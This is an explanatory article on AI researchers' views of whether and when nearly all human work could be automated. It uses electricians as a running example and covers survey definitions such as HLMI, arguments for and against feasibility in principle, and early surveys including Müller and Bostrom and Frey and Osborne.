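# The feasibility of automating nearly all human work, according to AI researchers

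## What it means to automate all human work

The automation of all human work is a hypothetical stage of technology at which machines could do every job that people now do for pay. Near-complete automation is a weaker version, in which machines could do about 90 to 99 percent of that work. Since 1972, AI researchers have been surveyed on when some form of this might happen, and their answers differ by decades. This is partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because the questions have varied, from automating most professions to having machines do every task more cheaply than human workers. Electricians are a useful example for comparing these questions, because their job combines manual work, paperwork, judgement and dealing with customers.

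### Tasks and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as wiring a socket. An occupation is a job made up of many tasks. The *Electricians* page in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, lists 21 tasks. Some involve installing wiring, such as pulling insulated cable through conduit, connecting wires to circuit breakers, and fastening metal boxes to walls. Electricians also estimate costs, order supplies, train other workers, and advise managers on whether equipment is too dangerous to keep running.

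Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, based a survey of AI conference attendees on the distinction between tasks and jobs. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay, and noted that AI might do half of what a lawyer typically does without replacing the lawyer. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the same point about radiology in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Software may read a mammogram better than a radiologist, but O*NET lists twenty-six other tasks for the job, including comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues had also reviewed 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That count is years old and does not show what present systems can do, but automating a whole occupation still requires machines that can do every task in it.

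How much work counts as one task is a matter of choice. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the largest survey of AI researchers up to its time, with 2,778 respondents. They asked when a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home, given only a one-sentence description and the information a human would get. They classed this as one task, although it covers several O*NET entries. A machine that could do this would still fall well short of being an electrician. New houses are often the easier part of the trade. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, wiring is easier to reach during construction, while maintenance involves finding faults and repairing equipment that may be hard to reach.

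### Feasibility and adoption

Work is feasible to automate if someone could build machines to do it, even if nobody ever uses them. Adoption means that people actually use machines for the work. For single tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if a lab with the best resources could have a machine doing it within a year, regardless of whether any lab would choose to. By that test, a robot that wires houses can be feasible even if no such robot exists.

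Most US states require electricians to pass an examination and hold a licence. If a robot could wire houses perfectly but a state refused to let it work, automating the work would still be feasible, and the refusal would only limit adoption. O*NET blurs this distinction because it lists keeping a current licence as one of an electrician's 21 tasks, and rates it as more important than testing circuits. Anyone who checks a machine against every task on the list will therefore find one that it fails because it lacks legal standing, even if it can do the electrical work.

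Careful readers also confuse capability with deployment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it, and society measurably changes. These stages can be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing, for example, came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Yet the report's own summary says that one of the main survey forecasts, for the full automation of labor, "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The people who answered that survey question had been told to consider capability alone.

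One definition falls between the two ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most mental work. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, whether or not employers have bought it.

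### How well, and at what price

The median American electrician earned $29.98 an hour in May 2024. A robot that wired houses just as well but cost $100 an hour to run would count as automating the job under a survey question that asks only about quality, but not under one that also requires the machine to be cheaper. How long it takes to get from the first standard to the second depends as much on the cost of hardware and electricity as on AI.

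Many survey questions set no limit on the cost of running the system. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers only primarily non-physical occupations, allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The standard of quality also varies. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about machines able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) adopted that standard. Respondents presumably pictured a typical member of each profession, such as a typical electrician, though the literal wording sets a lower bar, because a typical human cannot wire a house. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) removed this ambiguity by comparing machines with "the median human paid to do that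 task". The Forecasting Research Institute uses a higher standard still, the professional who outperforms 90 percent of the others in the occupation.

### All and nearly all

Nineteen of the electrician's 21 tasks are just over 90 percent of the total. If a machine could do those nineteen, the two left for a person might be training apprentices and helping in emergencies, and most people would call the trade largely automatable.

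Zhang and colleagues applied their threshold of more than 90 percent to all economically relevant tasks taken together, so it could be met in very different ways. Machines might leave one or two tasks to people in every occupation, or they might do all the country's office work and leave whole trades, such as roofing and electrical work, to people. The Forecasting Research Institute rules out the second pattern, at least for desk work, by requiring 90 percent of the non-physical tasks within each occupation.

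A percentage of tasks is also different from a percentage of working hours or wages. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted unique tasks, so a task that fills millions of working days counts the same as one that a few specialists perform twice a year. They counted only current tasks, not new work that people might take up later. They also distinguished a collection of narrow systems, such as one that pulls cable and another that draws up estimates, from a single system able to do nearly everything. Either would make the electrician's work automatable, but the single system would be harder to achieve.

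Automating all human work could take much longer than automating 99 percent of it, because a single task that is hard to automate is enough to delay full automation. Someone who expects machines to master everything except the care of small children could, without contradiction, give an early date for 99 percent and a much later one for all.

### The definitions in the largest surveys

The largest surveys, which Grace and various colleagues have run since 2016, use two definitions of complete automation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A robot that needs an electrician standing by to help would not qualify, and HLMI would be delayed if people still did even one task better. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues based this wording on Müller and Bostrom's in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*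 (2017), and deliberately made it more demanding.

An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Labor as a whole is fully automatable when this is true of every occupation. The survey's definition requires only that such machines "could be built" for each occupation, even if nobody has built them.

Both definitions come with two instructions. Respondents are to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to leave out any aspect of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror, but a court that wants human jurors will not seat it, and respondents are to disregard that. The exclusion covers only the advantage itself. If some householders prefer a human electrician, respondents ignore that preference but still consider whether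 a machine could find the fault behind the wall. The instruction leaves open whether human-only work is a true exception to automation and excludes the question from the forecast.

In principle, the two definitions mean nearly the same thing, since little remains of the electrician's job once machines can do every task in it. Yet respondents have given them very different dates. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that human science continues without major negative disruption, so its answers apply only if no catastrophe halts research.

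### Probabilities attached to years

Surveyors usually ask how likely an event is by various years, rather than for a single date, so a full forecast is a curve. If *T* is the unknown year in which house wiring becomes feasible for machines, the curve is *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), the probability that this has happened by year *t*. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

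Respondents supply three points on a curve of probability over time. The surveyor either fixes the probabilities and asks for the years, or fixes the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 from now, and asks for the probabilities. In the first form, a roboticist might give house wiring a 10 percent chance of being automated within 5 years, 50 percent within 15 and 90 percent within 40. Both forms should produce the same curve, but people give later dates when the surveyor fixes the years. This is a framing effect, in which the way a question is put changes the answers even though its meaning stays the same.

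To get from three points to a full curve, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that climb from zero towards 100 percent. They then combine the individual curves into an aggregate forecast. Grace and colleagues average the heights of the *n* curves year by year:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

An average of this kind can hide disagreement among respondents and match none of their forecasts. If half were certain of success within ten years and the other half were certain it would take more than a century, the average probability would reach 50 percent by year ten and then stay there for the next ninety years.

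The 2023 survey's aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, so respondents, taken together, thought it equally likely to arrive later or never. The middle year of such a forecast can itself have a low probability. In the aggregate curve of Zhang and colleagues, the chance that HLMI has arrived is 42 percent by 2055, about 50 percent by 2060 and 57 percent by 2065, which leaves roughly a 14 percent chance for the whole decade around the midpoint and between 1 and 2 percent for 2060 itself. The curve reaches 10 percent in 2034 and 90 percent in 2107, so the arrival of HLMI in 2045 would not refute the forecast, and neither would its absence in 2060.

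The far end of these curves is less reliable than the middle. A gamma curve eventually approaches 100 percent, so it cannot properly represent a respondent who thinks the event is impossible. Grace and colleagues entered "never" in the 2023 data as 100 million years.

A stricter threshold can never be more likely to be met by a given year than an easier one. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do most professions as well as a typical person, so a consistent forecaster must date the second milestone no later than the first. Grace and colleagues concluded that, other things equal, surveys with easier thresholds should produce earlier dates. The thresholds in use differ as follows.

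| Threshold | Standard of quality | Limit on cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | None | Müller and Bostrom |
| 90 percent of tasks | At or above the level of a typical human | None | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| More than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person who does the task for pay | None | Zhang and colleagues |
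| 99 percent of tasks | At or above the level of a typical human | None | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| Every task (HLMI) | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Every occupation (full automation of labor) | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| All desk work: at least 90 percent of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | At most five times the cost of human labor | Forecasting Research Institute |

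## Can every job in principle be done by a machine?

Every threshold in the surveys presupposes that machines able to do the work could exist at some date. The argument that they could is short:

1. People do their work with their brains and bodies, helped by tools.
2. Brains and bodies are physical systems.
3. People can build other systems that match what brains and bodies do at work.
4. An occupation is a bundle of such activities and nothing more.

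If all this is true, people could build machines to do every occupation.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which draws part of its support from the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine, given the right program, can do the work of every other computing machine. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a Stanford lecture, quoted Turing's practical conclusion that nobody needs "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs". In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, a quantum one if necessary, can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe and reject an argument based on this principle. It holds that the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws, so a quantum computer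 could simulate it as precisely as anyone likes. Nobody has proved Deutsch's conjecture. Physical jobs such as an electrician's would also require hands and sensors, because a simulation alone can't pull cable.

The other argument is that human workers are themselves physical systems. An electrician, for example, can trace a fault behind a wall using the energy from a few meals a day, so no law of nature forbids a physical system that does this. This does not show that a machine could do the job for less than an electrician, as HLMI requires, because the argument is about what is physically possible and not about cost.

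| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Part of the mind is not physical | Brains and bodies are physical systems |
| Skilled workers know things that nobody can write down | People can build systems that match brains and bodies |
| Mathematics cannot model a mind | People can build systems that match brains and bodies |
| No feasible procedure can learn human behaviour from data | People can build systems that match brains and bodies |
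| Some work has value because a person does it | An occupation is a bundle of activities and nothing more |

The first of these plays little part in the debate among AI researchers. Even Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists. The physicist Roger Penrose takes a related position, suggesting that human thought is a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) includes him in a catalogue of sceptical arguments. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers might never match people, but a different device that used the same physics might still be built.

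### Simon's deadline and Nilsson's test

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" (quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn*, 2020). He had been making similar claims since a talk in 1957. According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of forecasts from that period, one reason for the optimism was that most early researchers expected to find out how people think within a matter of years, and then to program it.

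Simon had asserted that machines would be able to do the work by 1985, but none could. The argument from physical systems implies only that the work will become feasible at some point, so his failed prediction does not refute it. According to RealClearHistory, his mistake may have been one of timing, and he was working when all the world's computers together had less power than a single smartphone of 2020.

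Still, the failure of Simon's prediction counts against his method, which was to extrapolate from a few early programs to everything people do. It also shows how little people commit to when they claim only that machines could in principle do every job. Because that claim has no date, the passing years cannot test it as they tested Simon's.

Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, argued in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) that real human-level AI would imply the ability to automate most of the tasks people perform for pay. He proposed replacing Turing's test of conversation with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Müller and Bostrom's criterion of "most human professions" in effect sets a passing score for this test.

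The test replaces a dispute about whether machines think with a count of the jobs they can do, but the count has problems too. If a job counts only when a machine can do all of it, a machine that could do 19 of the electrician's 21 tasks would not raise the count. Engineers could also raise the fraction of jobs automated by building thousands of special-purpose systems, none of them generally intelligent. Nilsson recognized this and argued for general systems that could learn a job by being taught, as people do.

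### Knowledge that nobody can write down

An experienced electrician can often feel through the screwdriver that a terminal is loose, but could not write instructions that would teach an apprentice to do the same. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle for programmers of the time, because they had to spell out every step.

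The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based a critique of AI on Polanyi's idea. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that experts respond to a situation as a whole, drawing on long bodily experience, rather than following rules, even unconscious ones. The economist David Autor later used Polanyi's idea to explain the job market. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he argued that computers had taken over bookkeeping and repetitive production work, whose steps people could state, but had made much less headway with work that needs judgement, common sense or dexterity.

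Machine learning avoids the obstacle because nobody has to state the steps. Engineers can build a system that recognises faces without describing what a face looks like. They supply labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the system's answers fit the labels. In 2014, Autor thought the technique's results were uneven. By 2022, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, he had accepted that AI can infer tacit relationships that no programmer has specified.

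A machine may also do the work without the expert's knack. In 1965, according to RealClearHistory, Dreyfus claimed that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". A program beat Dreyfus himself two years later, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion by examining enormous numbers of positions, which is not how grandmasters play. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Tacit knowledge therefore makes it hard to copy an expert's rules into a program, but engineers have other ways to build a chess player.

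Machine-learning systems need either examples or a score to learn from, and for much manual work neither is available in quantity. No archive records how a loose electrical terminal feels, for example. Landgrebe and Smith think this rules out automating such work. They argue that practical intelligence operates below consciousness and that "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". The word "ever" is hard to defend, because force sensors can record what a hand does, a person can guide a robot arm through a job, and a robot practising on its own can check whether the circuit works. But collecting such data is slow and expensive, which is a good reason to expect the trades to be automated late.

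### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument would apply even with unlimited data. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, makes this case against AGI, and the 2026 paper restates it. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which adapt, exchange energy with their environment and never settle into a fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only in part, so they conclude that nobody can write or train a program that behaves as these systems do.

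The central technical concept in the argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one case followed for long enough shows the same average as many cases observed at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single gambler who wins as often as he loses ends up losing about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If each gambler starts with $100, the average after a hundred rounds is about $13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

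Training minimises a machine-learning system's average error on past examples, and statistical theory guarantees similar performance later only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never supplies the same distribution twice. An electrician who opens a wall in an old house may find anything that seventy years of owners have left there, and training a machine on other houses does not guarantee that it will cope.

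The weak point of the argument is that the electrician has no guarantee either. Electricians have not seen every wall and they make mistakes, but customers hire them anyway. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, made this reply to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He observed that Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of mathematical proof from self-driving cars, when the sensible comparison is with human drivers, who have accidents. He added that all models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads, and that people could not act if they tried to take in everything.

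Rapaport also separated two meanings of "cannot". Mathematicians may have no method today for modelling complex systems, or no such method may be possible. An impossibility claim requires the second meaning. Proving it would involve deriving a contradiction from the assumption that the method exists, as Turing did when he showed that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt. Rapaport found no such proof in the book, only evidence that present methods fall short and an appeal to the authority of Feynman and Heisenberg on whether mathematics could be revolutionised.

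The 2026 paper has a better answer to the quantum-simulation argument. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's some 10²⁶ interacting particles, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had them. This is a persuasive point about copying brains, but it matters less for jobs, because a machine that wires houses need not be a copy of an electrician. Rapaport distinguished simulating a person's behaviour (producing the same results by any method) from emulating it (going through the same inner steps), and most AI researchers want only to simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through life, but an employer who hires an electrician gets only one too.

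Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, with proofs that were not in any training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics follows strict rules and so is not a complex system in their sense. That would defend their general thesis, but their prediction as written makes no exception for mathematics.

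### The intractability proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, did offer a proof. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that human-level AI is therefore possible in principle. What they set out to prove is that learning it from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data, so that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy".

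They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and make her task as easy as they can. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution 𝒟 of situations paired with human behaviours. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a program that would succeed is certain to exist. Her own program may be no longer than some limit *K*. It does not have to be very human-like. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set that people might show in situation *s*, her program *A* must satisfy

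Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them. Random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complicated, though no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. She need not succeed every time, either; a small probability of finding such a program is enough.

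A method counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. To show that no tractable method exists, van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets sample inputs, each with a one-bit label, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. The puzzle is intractable because it is NP-hard, as Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). This means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

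The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a tractable learning method.
2. Give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle in place of human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, repeat the whole procedure several times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
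5. This solves the puzzle quickly and with high probability, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

The error is in step 2, according to Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on any distribution that a fast program can generate. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replaced human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The same steps then "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, but machines have classified them well since 2012. The steps would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

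Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, chess players make legal moves and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. The distributions that no method can learn include ones built from cryptographic functions, which are designed to hide any pattern. Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, and adds that when they use pen and paper, the intermediate steps may give a learning method the information it needs. In any case, jobs such as an electrician's do not require encrypting messages by hand.

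Guerzhoy's criticism defeats the proof as it stands. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. He does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody has proved that either. The theorem also describes how the required computation grows as *n* increases without limit, but does not show whether the situations an electrician meets are large enough for that growth to matter. Finally, the proof is about machines that behave like people, and a machine that found faults by a method no human would use could do the job well and still fail Dr. Ingenia's test.

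The proof also relies on the unproved assumption that no fast method, even one that uses random choices, solves NP-hard problems. This is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm is faster than exponential, but its running time is still not a fixed power of *n*, so it does not contradict the assumption. It does weaken the case for the word "astronomical", because NP-hardness alone does not determine how quickly computing time grows, and the refuted hypothesis was a standard reason for expecting exponential growth. Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of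 P ≠ NP, followed in November, but P versus NP itself was still open in December, as *Quanta Magazine* reported in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy questions whether sceptics can assume that P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred, and he finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. This does not fully answer van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour. It does count against any broader claim that no feasible process leads to human abilities, though evolution took billions of years and happened across a whole planet.

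### Work that needs a person

Some jobs are more than a set of tasks, because it matters who performs them. Computers have outplayed the best human chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. Spectators of chess and athletics want to see what a person can achieve, so a machine could reproduce every movement of an athlete and still not supply what they paid for.

Jurors and priests may also have to be human, for different reasons. A defendant has a right to be judged by other citizens, though a legislature could change that rule. Many believers would say that a sacrament performed by a machine is not a sacrament, a belief that engineering could not change.

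Care work is harder to classify. Much of it is lifting, washing, giving medicines and watching for falls, and a patient might well prefer a machine for some of that. But part of what a hospice visitor gives is the time of someone who could have been elsewhere. One test of whether a machine can do a job is whether customers would still feel they had received the service after learning that a machine provided it. A householder who learns that a robot rewired the kitchen will check that the lights work, but a widow may feel that nobody comforted her if she learns that her chaplain was a machine.

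Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human. That is reasonable in a survey about technology, since the objection grants that machines might have all the necessary skills. But the argument's conclusion should be qualified to say that machines could do every occupation except to the extent that people are paying for a person. The amount of work this excludes depends on what people want, and it could grow if machines made everything else cheap.

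### Possible at all, and possible with present methods

The argument from physical systems covers machines built by any method, so it would be just as sound if today's neural networks proved inadequate. Much of the opposition is about methods. Landgrebe and Smith allow that a brain's behaviour would be computable if anyone had the equations, and van Rooij and colleagues call human-level AI possible in principle. A survey respondent who answers "never" may mean that no such machine could exist, or only that nobody will ever build one.

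For its report *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society in the field, collected 475 responses, most of them from academics. Of these respondents, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. This figure does not show how many thought AGI impossible, because someone who expected a new design to produce it within ten years would have given the same answer.

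When the AAAI published the report in March 2025, the best AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 that task length had risen to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to the evaluation organisation METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). This fast progress does not show that the 76 percent were wrong, because it is not clear that scaling produced it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in what models can do have come more from better algorithms than from additional computing power. Whether those algorithms count as "current approaches" depends on how each respondent understood the phrase. The progress is consistent with doubts that size alone would be enough,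 but it is much harder to reconcile with the view that progress would stall without a completely new kind of system.

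## The first surveys, 2012 to 2019: most professions, seventy occupations, 99 percent of tasks

Arguments about what is possible in principle give no dates, so researchers have polled people who work on AI, at first only occasionally and in small numbers. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in 1972. In 2006, the organisers of a conference marking fifty years of the field asked when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent chose more than fifty years and 41 percent chose never. Müller and Bostrom, who collected these results, wanted a question about what machines can do and chose to ask about jobs.

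### Most human professions

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. They avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated the survey with one school of thought, and asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such machines, and could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

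The four groups had very different outlooks. Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists, and were often critical of claims that progress would be easy. Attendees of two AGI conferences mostly did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The other two groups were members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

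| Group | Answers | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All (median) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The averages, 2081 for a 50 percent chance and 2183 for a 90 percent chance, were much later than the medians because a few people chose dates centuries away and nobody could offset them by choosing a date in the past.

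Two people ticked "never" for the 10 percent chance, seven (4.1 percent) for the 50 percent chance and 28 (16.5 percent) for the 90 percent chance. Someone who thinks such machines have an 80 percent chance of ever arriving should tick "never" for the 90 percent chance, so that answer doesn't imply that the machines are impossible. Müller and Bostrom left all the "never" answers out of their medians, so their 90 percent date is too early to represent the whole group. If the other 142 people all gave a year, the median for all 170 respondents would be about the 85th earliest answer, not the 71st.

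Some respondents may not have thought very hard about their answers. An earlier question listed research approaches that might lead to the machines, and 17.8 percent of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet at least 20 of them did not tick "never" when later asked by what year there would be an even chance of the machines existing. Only 4.1 percent chose robotics as an important approach, although a machine that could do most professions would have to do a lot of manual work. A third chose "embodied systems", which overlaps with robotics, but many respondents were probably thinking about intelligence rather than manual work.

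The word "most" was also unclear. Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged that they should have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. A country has many small occupations and a few very large ones, so machines could be able to do most occupations while most workers still had jobs that no machine could do.

The biggest weakness was the sample. The AGI conferences supplied 42 percent of the answers, and Müller and Bostrom had organised one of those conferences and hosted the other. Anyone who belonged to more than one group answered once but was counted in each. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the theory conference, refused to take part and wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether such absences had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents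 to reply, but only three did, too few to tell. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suspected that a more typical group of experts would be more cautious. In 2016 he asked 193 Fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said it would never happen. But superintelligence is much harder to reach than competence at most jobs, so a Fellow could have answered "more than 25 years" and still agreed that machines had an even chance of reaching competence at most jobs by 2040.

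### Seventy occupations

While Müller and Bostrom asked about all professions together, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne went through them one by one. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that 47 percent of US employment is at risk of automation, a figure that has been widely quoted.

They started by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. For each occupation, they read the O*NET description and asked whether its tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They labelled an occupation 1 only if they thought every task in it was automatable, and otherwise 0. The 37 occupations labelled 1 included accountants, taxi drivers,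 paralegals and cashiers, while the 33 labelled 0 included doctors, plumbers, clergy and waiters.

The labelling question gives no date. Taken literally, it is about what the equipment of 2013 could do with enough data. The time frame that people usually attach to the 47 percent figure comes from the discussion of the results, where Frey and Osborne write of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

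They argued that machines could already do almost any task, given enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots had trouble recognising objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular ones, and recovering after they dropped something.
- **Creative intelligence.** A program could easily produce something new, but nobody could state what makes a new idea valuable precisely enough to program it.
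- **Social intelligence.** Negotiation, persuasion and care require a worker to read other people's emotions and respond sensibly, and machines were poor at both.

O*NET has no rating for how automatable a job is, so Frey and Osborne picked nine ratings that reflect the bottlenecks to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of these ratings measure how much ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is rated low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

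The next step was to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. From an occupation's nine ratings it computes a score *f*, and then converts the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 0.85 gives 70 percent, and a score of −1.7 gives about 15 percent. The classifier, a Gaussian process, assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. It also allows the ratings to interact, so originality, for example, might matter only in jobs that need little dexterity.

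To test the method, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a simpler linear model. This shows that the labels follow a pattern in the ratings, but not that they are right, because the test checked the predictions only against other labels, which were also opinions. Frey and Osborne accepted that nobody can know whether a job is automatable until someone automates it.

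They then scored 702 occupations, which covered about 138 million American jobs. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of those jobs, or about 65 million. Those between 0.3 and 0.7 accounted for 19 percent, and those below 0.3 for 33 percent. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and some large occupations fall close to them. Carpenters, at 0.72, count as high-risk, while janitors, at 0.66, do not.

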